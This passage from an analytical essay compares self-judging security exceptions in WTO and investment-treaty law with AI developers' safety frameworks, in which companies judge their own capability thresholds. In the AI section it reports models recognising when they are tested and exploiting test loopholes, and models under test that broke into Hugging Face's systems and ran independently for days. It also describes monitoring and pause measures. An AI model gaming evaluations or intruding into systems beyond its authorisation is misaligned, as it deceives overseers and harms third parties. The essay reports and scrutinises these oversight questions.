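|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, transit restrictions (April 2019) | Yes | Passed | Members adopted the report |
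| Saudi Arabia, broadcast piracy (June 2020) | Yes | Passed on lawyers, failed on prosecution | Saudi Arabia appealed into the void; the parties later ended the dispute |
| United States, steel and aluminium (four reports, December 2022) | No | Not reached | The United States appealed into the void |
| United States, Hong Kong labels (December 2022) | No | Not reached | The United States appealed into the void |

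Members have adopted only one of these seven reports, the one in which the security claim succeeded. The seven also seem to be the only reports so far that decide whether such a claim is valid. The American claim also affected a later case, about duties that China had imposed on American goods in response to the steel tariffs. China argued that the tariffs were really safeguards, the GATT's emergency limits on imports, against which the rules allow some retaliation. In August 2023 the panel in the WTO's *China* (2023) rejected this defence. It reasoned that the safeguard rules do not apply to measures that a government has taken under Article XXI, and that the United States had taken the tariffs under that article. The American security claim therefore deprived China of its argument for retaliating, even though it had failed to justify the tariffs. China also appealed to the Appellate Body,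 which had no members left to hear the case.

The United States caused the void by blocking appointments to the Appellate Body, which require consensus. It began doing so several years before the body stopped work, and did so for the hundredth time on 25 September 2026 (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). By 24 November the count had reached 102. That day Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, presented the proposal to fill the seats (WTO, 2026, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*). The United States replied that the Appellate Body had created new rights and obligations, and recalled having identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

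In 2020 a group of WTO members including the EU, China and Brazil set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement to get around the blockade. Under it, arbitrators hear appeals between participants. It had 61 participants by early 2026 and had resolved two appeals, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The United States has not joined. If one participant challenged another's security measure, the ruling would be final, but no such case has yet gone through the arrangement.

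WTO Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala called it a "myth" that the dispute system has stopped functioning (The Jakarta Post, *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform*, 2026). Members have brought 55 new cases since the Appellate Body stopped work. In the two years to early 2026, they adopted panel reports in five disputes without an appeal and settled eight others. The system still works when the losing side is willing to accept the result, as was roughly the case under the GATT before 1995.

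### The American proposals to end review

When the United States appealed in January 2023, it also said it would ask members for an authoritative interpretation of Article XXI, a reading that panels would have to follow. It has since made two different proposals.

In December 2024, the Biden administration proposed that WTO panels should not judge security claims. The blog post *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* explains that members harmed by a security measure could still have brought a non-violation complaint, which covers lost benefits and had been open to Nicaragua in 1986. A panel could have helped to work out a "rebalancing", meaning that the harmed member could withdraw trade benefits of its own.

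The proposal resembles the redress that the American delegate described to Australia in 1947. It would also have meant that a country making a security claim could lose trade in return. The remedy would do little against a complete embargo like the one on Nicaragua, but it would suit a tariff well. A country whose steel exports had fallen by a billion dollars could raise duties on American goods to match, without anyone having to decide whether steel mattered to American defence.

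However, a non-violation complaint normally succeeds only if the complainant could not reasonably have expected the measure. A defendant could argue that every member has known since 1947 that others might act for security reasons. The remedy would be useful only if the interpretation ruled out that argument.

In March 2026 the Trump administration made a simpler proposal, asking members to agree that each decides for itself whether a measure is necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances exists. A panel would then "limit its report to the Dispute Settlement Body to note the invocation". The paper does not mention non-violation complaints, and the blog post asked whether the administration still regarded them as the proper remedy.

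The proposal would give governments more than the American drafters of 1947 wanted, and it goes further than the argument the American government had made for it three months earlier. Some members had compared the security exception with the WTO's practice of letting countries declare themselves "developing", which the United States wants to end. In a footnote to a paper of December 2025, USTR replied that development is measurable, whereas only a member can judge what its security interests are, whether they are essential and what it considers necessary to protect them. This is a reasonable distinction, but the footnote does not mention the exception's triggers, such as whether goods are arms or whether a war is under way, which are at least as measurable as a country's development.

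In the March paper, the United States complained that members neglect their duty to report subsidies. It concluded that criticism from other governments is too weak an incentive and wanted concrete disadvantages for members that break this duty. That position is also in tension with its proposal for Article XXI, under which criticism from other governments would be almost the only restraint left on a false security claim.

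Its main argument is that litigation over security is futile, because no government will withdraw a measure it considers essential. The record gives this some support, since the United States kept the sugar restriction that a panel ruled against in 1984 and the steel tariffs that panels ruled against in 2022. But the United States never faced authorised retaliation in those cases. In the steel case, this was because it had appealed to a body that it was keeping empty.

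Under Article IX of the agreement that created the WTO, members can adopt an authoritative interpretation only with the votes of three-fourths of all members, or 125 of 166. The article also forbids members to use interpretations to get around the rules for amending the treaties, so opponents could argue that the proposal is really an amendment. Members almost always act by consensus and have never adopted an interpretation by a three-fourths vote.

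The American proposal looks unlikely to win that many votes. In the Hong Kong case, Brazil, Canada, the EU, Norway, Russia and Singapore largely agreed with the 2019 panel's definition of an emergency, which assumes that panels can review whether one exists. The EU votes for its 27 states, so it would need only about 15 other members to defeat the proposal. Some governments that dislike review might still support the proposal, particularly if they expect to use the exception themselves.

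The wider reform talks have moved slowly. Since June 2026, four ambassadors have coordinated them, covering decision-making, development, unfair competition, and foundational issues such as non-discrimination. None of these topics is specifically about security, and members discuss dispute settlement separately. Peter Ungphakorn, a former WTO official, wrote in Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) that members hope for some outcome at the 2028 ministerial conference, but that they were more realistically "keeping the discussion alive" until politics allowed real movement. In October members discussed making panel reports final, which would end appeals into the void, though a country that relies on such appeals has little reason to agree.

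### Whether review caused the damage

The American government blames the panels for the damage to the WTO. In its December 2025 paper, it argued that litigating security "undermines public trust in the WTO by dragging the organization into inherently political matters". One could extend this argument to explain the whole breakdown by saying that governments left the exception alone until panels began to interpret it.

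Security claims began to multiply before any panel ruled on the exception in April 2019. Russia's transit restrictions came first, followed by the Gulf states' measures in June 2017 and the United States' tariffs in March 2018. Security claims had not become more common after 1995, when defendants lost their veto over rulings.

Review of security claims does not explain the blocking of Appellate Body appointments either. The United States began refusing appointments before any panel had ruled on Article XXI, and the Appellate Body never ruled on it. American complaints were about other matters, such as the Appellate Body's treatment of duties on dumped and subsidised goods.

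A better version of the American argument is that strict review of other exceptions may have made the security exception more attractive. When the United States imposed safeguard duties on steel in 2002, the Appellate Body ruled against them, and President Bush withdrew them in December 2003. A later president who wanted to protect steel could reasonably expect another safeguard to fail. No panel had yet interpreted Article XXI, and the United States had long held that none could. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the Trump administration did impose safeguard duties in early 2018, on solar panels and washing machines.

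The erosion had therefore begun before panel review, probably for political reasons. Relations between the United States and China were worsening, Russia had gone to war with its neighbour, and a new American administration cared less than its predecessors about the example it set. In 2018 China, the EU, Canada and others retaliated against American farm goods. American officials had feared this kind of harm in 1951, but this time the United States kept its tariffs in place.

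The panels probably made agreement on reform harder. After the 2022 reports, the United States added the security exception to its complaints about dispute settlement, so members who want the Appellate Body back may now have to satisfy it on that issue too. But if the panels had only noted the American claim, as the United States wanted, the tariffs would have stayed in place anyway, and other governments would have had no ruling to cite against them.

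So far, little evidence supports the opposite claim, that review restrains governments. The United States introduced the Hong Kong labelling rule a year after the first ruling, and the duties on kitchen cabinets three years after losing the steel cases. But no government that lost a ruling on the security exception has had to accept it as final, so these cases are weak evidence of how governments would behave if rulings were final.

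## How treaty drafters answered the courts, 2006–2026

A government that objects to judicial review can change the wording of its next treaty. In 1986 the ICJ ruled against the United States on a clause that used the word "necessary" without "it considers". The United States later began writing "it considers necessary" into its investment treaties, and states including Canada, Japan and Turkey adopted similar wording. *Self-Judging Security Exception Clause as a Kind of Carte Blanche* reports that, as of 2022, a United Nations database listed 148 investment agreements since 2005 with a self-judging security exception. States have signed more than 3,000 investment treaties, many of them long before 2005, so most still lack such a clause.

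Some governments then reinforced the clause by adding a bar on review. The dates only loosely support reading these additions as a reply to the Argentine awards. India and Singapore signed their agreement in June 2005, a month after the CMS award, so they had probably settled its text before the tribunal ruled. The United States signed its agreement with Peru in April 2006, six months before the LG&E tribunal remarked that it would review even a self-judging clause for good faith. The American drafters may have wanted to prevent tribunals from treating their new clauses as the CMS tribunal had treated an old one. They repeated the Peru footnote in agreements with Colombia, Panama and South Korea in 2006 and 2007, and Australia and South Korea included something similar in 2014.

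### The designs compared

The table compares the main designs by who decides whether the trigger exists, who decides necessity, and what a tribunal may review.

| Design | Example and wording | Who decides the trigger | Who decides necessity | What a tribunal may review | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Necessary" alone | US–Argentina, 1991: "measures necessary for" | No trigger listed | The tribunal | Everything | The Argentine awards |
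| "It considers", with a closed list | GATT Article XXI(b), 1947: "which it considers necessary", under three heads | The tribunal | The government | The trigger, good faith and a plausible connection | Russia – Traffic in Transit (2019) |
| "It considers", with no list | US–Mexico–Canada Agreement, 2018: "measures that it considers necessary" | No trigger listed | The government | Probably good faith | None known |
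| The same, with a footnote | US–Peru, 2006: a tribunal "shall find that the exception applies" | No trigger listed | The government | Disputed | Seda v. Colombia (2024), on an identical footnote |
| An annex barring review | India–Belarus, 2018: security decisions "shall be non-justiciable" | The government | The government | Nothing about the security decision | None known |
| "It considers", with a ban on abuse | China–Japan–South Korea, 2012: no use "as a means of avoiding its obligations" | The tribunal | The government | The trigger, and whether the government was evading the treaty | None known |
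| Outside fact-finding | GATT Article XII, 1947: "a serious decline in its monetary reserves" | The International Monetary Fund (IMF) supplies the findings | Other members, or a panel | The trigger and necessity | India – Quantitative Restrictions (1999) |

Even a clause that says only "necessary" leaves a government some discretion. In 2011 India cancelled a contract giving a company called Devas the use of satellite frequencies, partly because its armed forces wanted them. Deutsche Telekom, a shareholder, sued under a treaty that allowed restrictions only "to the extent necessary" for essential security. The tribunal said in 2017 that it would defer somewhat to India and would not ask whether cancellation was India's only option. But it thought unlimited deference would make the investor's protections "wholly nugatory", and it rejected India's defence.

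Some newer treaties forbid a party to use the exception arbitrarily or to avoid its obligations. A tribunal would probably infer the same limits from the general duty of good faith, but the express words give it a textual basis for reviewing a government's motives. Critics said the 2019 panel lacked such a basis when it reviewed Russia's measures. The express words also make it harder to argue that only governments may enforce the duty.

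### The American footnote before a tribunal

*Angel Samuel Seda and others v. Republic of Colombia* (2024) is the first award to apply the American footnote. ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, handled the case, as it had the Argentine ones. Angel Seda and other American investors planned a luxury hotel and apartment complex, the Meritage, near Medellín. They had commissioned a study of the land's ownership and obtained a certificate from the Attorney General's Office that no criminal investigation involved the land. But a convicted drug trafficker had owned it until 2004, and at least ten transactions followed within three years. In 2016 prosecutors seized the land under a law that targets the proceeds of crime. The investors claimed more than $255 million.

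Colombia at first defended the seizure as a public welfare measure. It invoked the security exception only in 2022, in its last written pleading before the hearing, arguing that new evidence connected the land to the Oficina de Envigado, a criminal organisation. The exception has no list of triggers, and its footnote, identical to the one in the Peru agreement, provides that a tribunal "shall find that the exception applies".

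Colombia argued that the tribunal therefore had to dismiss the case. The United States supported this, and the minutes of the negotiations record an American delegate saying that use of the exception "is not subject to court review". The investors replied that the exception protected only the measure, so Colombia could keep the land but had to pay for it.

The tribunal rejected both arguments. It reasoned that the investors' reading would leave the exception with no effect, because a tribunal that finds an unlawful expropriation would normally order compensation anyway. It also refused to treat the footnote as a bar on review. Because the footnote begins "For greater certainty", the tribunal took it to explain the exception without adding to it. A tribunal that "shall find" something still has to make a finding, and the footnote does not specify the standard of review. The tribunal also noted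 that Colombia had agreed with India in 2009 that security decisions under their investment treaty "shall be non-justiciable", so Colombia knew how to exclude review explicitly.

The tribunal reviewed Colombia's use of the exception for good faith and borrowed the plausibility test from the WTO panel of 2019. Colombia passed easily, as the tribunal accepted that fighting organised crime was an essential security interest. The investors complained that Colombia had merely relabelled a welfare measure, but the tribunal replied that the forfeiture law had always targeted drug money and that criminal investigations turn up new facts.

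The tribunal also found a plausible connection between the seizure and that interest, relying on the land's history and the related investigations. It said it would have hesitated if the seizure had been unconnected with the fight against organised crime in place, time and the people involved. The published award leaves out many details of the investigations, so outsiders can only partly check this finding.

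The tribunal dismissed the case in June 2024. It left the Colombian courts to decide whether the investors had bought the land honestly and whether they had any right to compensation.

### Whether the tribunal read the footnote correctly

The footnote most naturally means that the exception applies once a party invokes it. The legal scholars José Alvarez and Kathryn Khamsi had read this kind of wording as ruling out even good-faith review. The tribunal had rejected the investors' argument because it would have made the exception pointless, but its own reading made the footnote nearly pointless, since it applied the same test it would have applied without the footnote. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, criticizes the tribunal for acknowledging states' power to define their own exceptions and then restricting that power by demanding wording that was too explicit.

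Two years earlier, *Self-Judging Security Exception Clause as a Kind of Carte Blanche* had defended a reading like the tribunal's. It argues that the footnote takes effect only if a party "invokes" the exception, and that a state must exercise any treaty right in good faith. It adds that states cannot agree to abolish the duty of good faith, because the rule that treaties bind their parties already includes it. This last point shows that Colombia still owed the United States good faith, but not that arbitrators could enforce the duty.

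A better defence is that investors did not negotiate the treaty and cannot protect themselves by demanding a better clause, so there is good reason to make governments exclude review in unmistakable terms. The tribunal relied on this reasoning when it warned about the risk to investors' legal certainty. The rule is sensible for future drafters, but it is hard on two governments that wrote "shall find" in 2006, before any tribunal had ruled on such a clause.

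The footnote could also limit review without ending it. *Carte Blanche* suggests that it extends the government's discretion from necessity to every other part of the clause, so a tribunal could not decide for itself what counts as an essential security interest. The Seda tribunal did not need this reading, because it thought the open wording already left the choice of interests largely to the state.

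### India's annexes

A government that wants no review is now more likely to copy India. India's 2005 annex with Singapore bars review only of the "merits" of a security decision, so a lawyer could still argue that the government's honesty is a separate question that a tribunal may review. India's 2018 annex with Belarus drops the word "merits" to prevent that argument. It also protects a government's decision to invoke the exception at any time, even after arbitration has begun. If Colombia's treaty had contained these words, the investors could not have argued that the government invoked the exception too late.

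India has also applied the idea to older treaties. In 2017 India and Bangladesh issued a joint interpretative note that treats security decisions under their 2009 investment treaty as non-justiciable. Unlike a new treaty, such a note could be unfair to existing investors. An investor who built a factory in 2012 may have relied on a treaty that seemed to allow arbitration of any dispute about the factory. Some of the Argentine tribunals thought a government's later statements should not reduce rights on which investors had relied.

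The legal case for the annexes is otherwise strong, because states do not have to accept arbitration and two governments can agree to accept it for everything except security. But the annexes leave investors with only the local courts and whatever help their own governments will give. No tribunal seems to have applied one of these annexes, so it is unclear whether arbitrators would accept a state's plainly dishonest security claim without comment.

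### Why a list of triggers matters

A closed list of triggers gives a tribunal a factual question it can decide without judging a government's fears, such as whether two countries were at war or whether a cargo was ammunition. The government still decides whether its response was necessary, but that judgment counts only if the tribunal finds that the listed circumstance existed. The Seda tribunal had no such question to answer and could ask only whether Colombia was honest and whether the seizure had some connection with crime. A well-prepared government can usually satisfy a tribunal on both.

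The WTO cases also suggest that triggers, such as the requirement of an emergency, do the most to limit security claims. Five of the six panel reports that rejected such a claim did so for lack of an emergency. Four of those five concerned the same American tariffs, so they are weaker evidence than five separate disputes would be.

The disadvantage is that a list reflects the dangers its drafters had in mind, which for the GATT were atomic materials, arms and war. A government today may reasonably worry that a rival could use telephone network equipment to spy on it or shut the network down. But the equipment is not a weapon, and relations between the two countries may be normal. The government would have to argue that the situation is an emergency or that the network supplies its army, and it might lose even if its fears were justified.

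Drafters can respond by adding to the list of situations a security exception covers. The exception in the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a trade agreement that 15 Asian and Pacific countries signed in 2020, includes measures to protect critical public infrastructure, such as communications, power and water. A panel could still decide whether a network belongs in that category, although the category is broad. The agreement also adds "national emergency" to war and international emergencies. In many countries the president or cabinet can declare a national emergency, so a government might be able to meet this condition by declaring one.

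Other drafters keep the list but no longer let it limit the exception. The 2018 treaty between India and Belarus protects action that a party considers necessary for its essential security interests, "including but not limited to" the examples that follow. The clause looks much like Article XXI of the GATT, but a government whose measure matches none of the examples can still rely on the general words. The list therefore only helps governments, because a measure that matches an example is almost certainly covered.

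### One dispute under three clauses

Suppose a foreign company owns a container port. The government says the company passes shipping records to a rival power's intelligence service, and orders it to sell the port to a local buyer within ninety days. Relations with that power are cool but normal. The company takes the government to arbitration and shows that the buyer is a minister's business partner, who had offered the same low price a year before anyone mentioned spying.

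The treaty's security exception might take any of these forms:

- **Closed trigger:** "In time of war or other emergency in international relations, a party may take any measure that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests."
- **Open list:** "A party may take any measure that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, including in time of war or other emergency in international relations."
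- **No review:** the open-list wording, followed by "No tribunal may review a party's decision to rely on this article."

Under the closed trigger, the tribunal asks whether there was an emergency. There was none, so the exception fails and the tribunal decides whether the forced sale broke the treaty. It never has to decide whether the minister was corrupt or the company was spying.

Under the open list, the lack of an emergency does not matter. Forcing a suspected spy to sell a port is plainly connected with security, so the government passes that part of the test. The case then depends on whether the government acted honestly, which makes the company's evidence about the buyer essential. A tribunal that saw the earlier offer could well find bad faith. If the minister had been more careful and the offer had stayed secret, the government would probably win.

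Under the clause that does not allow review, the tribunal dismisses the case as soon as the government invokes the exception. The company can show the evidence about the buyer to a local court or a newspaper, but the arbitrators will not consider it.

Now suppose the accusation was true and the buyer was an ordinary port operator. The government wins under both of the wider clauses. Under the closed trigger, it loses the exception even though it acted honestly, and it may have to compensate the company. The harm is limited because investment tribunals usually award money, and the company still doesn't get the port. In a trade dispute, a government that loses is expected to withdraw the measure itself, so a list that is too narrow does more harm.

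### The balance-of-payments exception

Under another GATT exception, outsiders establish the facts. Article XII lets a member restrict imports to protect its balance of payments, the record of its payments to and from the rest of the world. The restrictions must go no further than necessary to stop or prevent a serious decline in the member's monetary reserves, or to rebuild reserves that are very low. The member must also consult a committee of other members.

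Under Article XV, the members consult the IMF, which routinely collects figures on reserves. They must accept its findings of statistical fact and its determination of what counts as a serious decline. The government claiming the exception therefore does not make the final decision on whether the trigger has been met, or on whether its restrictions go further than necessary.

A WTO panel relied on the IMF in the late 1990s, when the United States challenged import restrictions that India had justified under a similar provision for developing countries. India held about $25 billion in reserves in November 1997, and the IMF told the panel that $16 billion would have been adequate. India argued that the committee and the WTO's General Council, not a panel, should judge such restrictions. The panel and the Appellate Body rejected this argument and ruled against India in 1999. India removed the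 restrictions over the next two years.

In 2026 the United States notified the WTO that it was using Article XII to impose a temporary 10 per cent surcharge on imports. The surcharge took effect on 24 February and was due to expire on 24 July unless Congress extended it (WTO, 2026). The IMF was invited to present its view of the American balance of payments, based on its latest regular review of the economy. American officials explained the measure at length and answered questions that other governments had sent in advance, although the United States was asking that same year for an end to review of security claims.

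Members asked how serious the American position was, and whether the method used to assess it matched the conditions in Article XII. They also asked why the surcharge was necessary and why it exempted certain countries and products. The exemptions were worth questioning because imports from an exempt country also use up foreign currency. An exemption may be harmless, but it can also suggest that the surcharge has another purpose, such as putting pressure on particular trading partners. Several governments urged the United States to consider removing the surcharge.

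The meeting ended without a conclusion. The chair, Ambassador R.G.S.P.K. Wijesekara of Sri Lanka, said members needed more time to decide whether further consultations were required, and that the committee would report to the General Council. The model is weak here because outsiders can supply the facts but the members still have to act on them. The committee works by consensus, so the government under examination can block an adverse conclusion. A member that wanted a ruling could ask for a panel, as the United States did against India, but a panel would almost certainly take longer than the five months the surcharge was meant to last.

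## AI developers as judges of their own thresholds, 2023–2026

Safety frameworks have no outside fact-finder like the IMF. The company that built an AI model also tests it, decides how dangerous it is and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, counts eleven companies that have since done the same and says these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

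### From capability level to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one such policy, sets two levels of dangerous capability in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In cybersecurity, a model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by running an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction.

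OpenAI's staff then run automated evaluations on the model, having decided in advance which scores would suggest that it has reached a level. They test a version that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals, and they give it the best available tools. The company still treats the results as a lower bound, since users often find ways to get more out of a model after its release. If the scores leave doubt, OpenAI can commission slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts.

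Staff compile the scores into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has reached the level. The group makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including doubts about the tests themselves.

The determination sets the safeguards OpenAI must apply. A model rated High needs protection against theft during development and safeguards against misuse before release. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what the safeguards for Critical models should be, so it promised to "halt further development" of any such model until it had.

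The evidence for these determinations has become less reliable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. It also reports that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that the threshold was becoming harder to rule out and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, so as not to rely on the determination alone.

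### Who decides, and who may overrule them

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, "will make the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. They rely on a Risk Report that Anthropic's own experts draft and other employees criticise. The board of directors learns of the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders without shares in the company that chooses some of the directors.

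The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks. Anthropic does not specify who decides whether the case depends on that argument. The Responsible Scaling Officer would probably decide, since the officer's duties include "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

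OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes a provision that lets the leadership decide without the advisory group, and another under which the board "may reverse a decision" where necessary.

Google DeepMind used to name three internal councils that would review its safety decisions. Version 3.0 of its framework replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". Amazon's testers must report any model that exceeds a threshold to the company's chief security officer, its lawyers and the senior vice president responsible for developing the model. Of these, the senior vice president presumably has the strongest reason to want the model released. Naver, a South Korean company, gives the final decision to its board or the board's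 risk committee.

The people who interpret the thresholds also mostly control the text. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. OpenAI's advisory group can recommend framework changes to the company's leadership. Google DeepMind leaves the review of changes to unnamed corporate bodies. None of these companies needs outside agreement, so each can amend a threshold it finds inconvenient as well as interpret it.

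### Clauses that relax the safeguards

Clauses about competitors give a developer discretion to apply weaker safeguards than it first promised, even after it has honestly determined that its model has reached a dangerous level.

OpenAI's clause applies if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, but only if it has rigorously confirmed the release and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

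Suppose a rival releases a model that will explain to anyone how to make a known nerve agent. OpenAI's filters would then prevent little, because a would-be poisoner could use the rival's model, but they would still annoy chemists with legitimate questions. This is the argument for the clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in such a case. The clause's weakness is that OpenAI itself assesses whether the overall risk would rise, and a second source of dangerous advice could matter if the first is unreliable or goes offline. Outsiders can still check whether some of the clause's conditions are met, because the rival's release and the announcement OpenAI would have to make are both public.

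When OpenAI's advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already create. It could therefore accept weaker safeguards for that reason without invoking the clause or announcing anything.

Anthropic changed its commitments more. In 2023 it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The commitment was never quite absolute. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, Anthropic allowed for the possibility that a model would need stronger safeguards than the company could immediately provide, and promised to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime. It also noted that it might lower its requirements if competitors lacked equivalent safeguards.

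Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment. Anthropic now lists both the safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt and those it will adopt regardless of what others do. It explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

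Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Neither commitment covers the more likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases but makes no promise.

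The change can be defended as candid, because a promise that a company expects to break is worth little. But it also removes the promise in close races, where the public would most want it because developers are more tempted not to wait than when they have a long lead. Anthropic's remaining triggers are also harder to verify than OpenAI's, because they depend on what competitors will build soon, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to judge this.

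Clauses of this kind have spread. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lets the company justify a release by arguing that it adds little to the risk competitors already create. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable an attack. Stelling and colleagues report a concern that, under such standards, each company that lowers its safeguards lowers the baseline for the rest. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, replies that fixed thresholds would put careful companies at a disadvantage.

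### Amending the thresholds

Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and several of the changes affect what counts as crossing a threshold. Its threshold for automated AI research refers to a doubling in the rate of progress, which readers pointed out could mean a doubling of researchers' productivity or of progress in the models themselves. In April Anthropic chose progress in the models, which is harder to reach because doubling research output does not necessarily make models improve twice as fast.

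In July Anthropic settled another ambiguity by deciding that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools were greatly accelerating research but something else, such as a shortage of computing power, was slowing it by the same amount. Its reason was that the steady trend might well continue. In May it had also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, two weeks before judging that its new model, Mythos 5, had not reached it.

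There are reasonable arguments for these changes. Anthropic wants the research threshold to mark the start of rapid self-improvement, and a definition that could be met without progress speeding up would not do that. But both clarifications of that threshold narrowed what counts as crossing it, and Anthropic made them while its models were getting closer to it.

In an earlier and smaller example, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024 and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Outsiders learned of the lapse only because the company disclosed it, and Anthropic alone decided to respond by extending the interval to six months, to avoid rushed testing.

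Anthropic at least records and explains its amendments, so readers can argue with them. Stelling and colleagues found that other developers explained their changes less. In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework under which outside experts would test its safeguards. The August 2025 version says only that the company "may" give such experts more information. xAI also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. By then it had released Grok 4, whose results in cybersecurity tests exceeded those thresholds.

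### OpenAI's cyber determinations in 2026

OpenAI used both kinds of discretion in its cybersecurity decisions within seven months. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to receive that rating. The company's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, described the rating as a precaution.

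The rating led to a dispute over which safeguards it required. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only where high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

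The phrase appears in the framework's description of the risk. The list of required safeguards next to it doesn't mention autonomy, and it requires protection against misalignment for any large-scale internal use of a High model. The critics' reading is therefore closer to the text. OpenAI's reading makes some sense given the safeguards' purpose, since a model that cannot act alone for long is less able to escape control. Like a state interpreting a treaty when no court can hear the dispute, OpenAI applied its own reading, and the critics could only object in public.

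In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Fortune, the models reportedly operated independently for days, which would seem to meet OpenAI's description of long-range autonomy. Outside experts said the company might already have passed its own red lines.

OpenAI's next determination concerned another model, Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI concluded from expert assessments and internal tests over the previous few days that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* that OpenAI responded by testing its safeguards and security more heavily. OpenAI also said that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

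On 18 August OpenAI described what it had done in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Some of the measures followed directly from the determination about Astra:

- OpenAI monitored every use of Astra with tools, and not only its training and testing. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that an urgent alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity.
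- It applied its strictest security rules to all work involving Astra. Some training and testing met those rules and continued, while a significant number of tasks stayed paused.

The company said the Hugging Face attack and the Astra finding together led it to take other steps. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. The monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

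These burdens followed from a finding that OpenAI could have avoided by waiting for clearer evidence. The episode is therefore evidence that a developer will sometimes judge itself harshly. But the attack in July may have influenced the timing, since a more favourable finding would have been hard to defend afterwards.

The measures are harder to compare with OpenAI's commitments in the framework. In 2025 OpenAI said it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August it was still only planning the update. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the rewrite as under way. Some work on Astra had continued in the meantime. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, or that its new security rules were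 the safeguards the framework called for. Outsiders cannot use the 2025 text to test the second answer, because it contains no standard for safeguards at the Critical level.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that further tests had convinced it that Astra was Critical, its first model at that level. It said the rating required stronger safeguards during development and before release. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" and describes strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions.

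OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after the "cannot rule out" statement. This did not in itself breach the framework, which allows OpenAI to release a Critical model once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. By September nobody disputed that Astra was dangerous. The important judgment was now whether OpenAI's protections were sufficient to release it, and OpenAI made that judgment too.

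### Scoring the frameworks

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, published scores for all twelve frameworks. They wanted to find out what each framework commits its company to do. They drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk reduction and governance.

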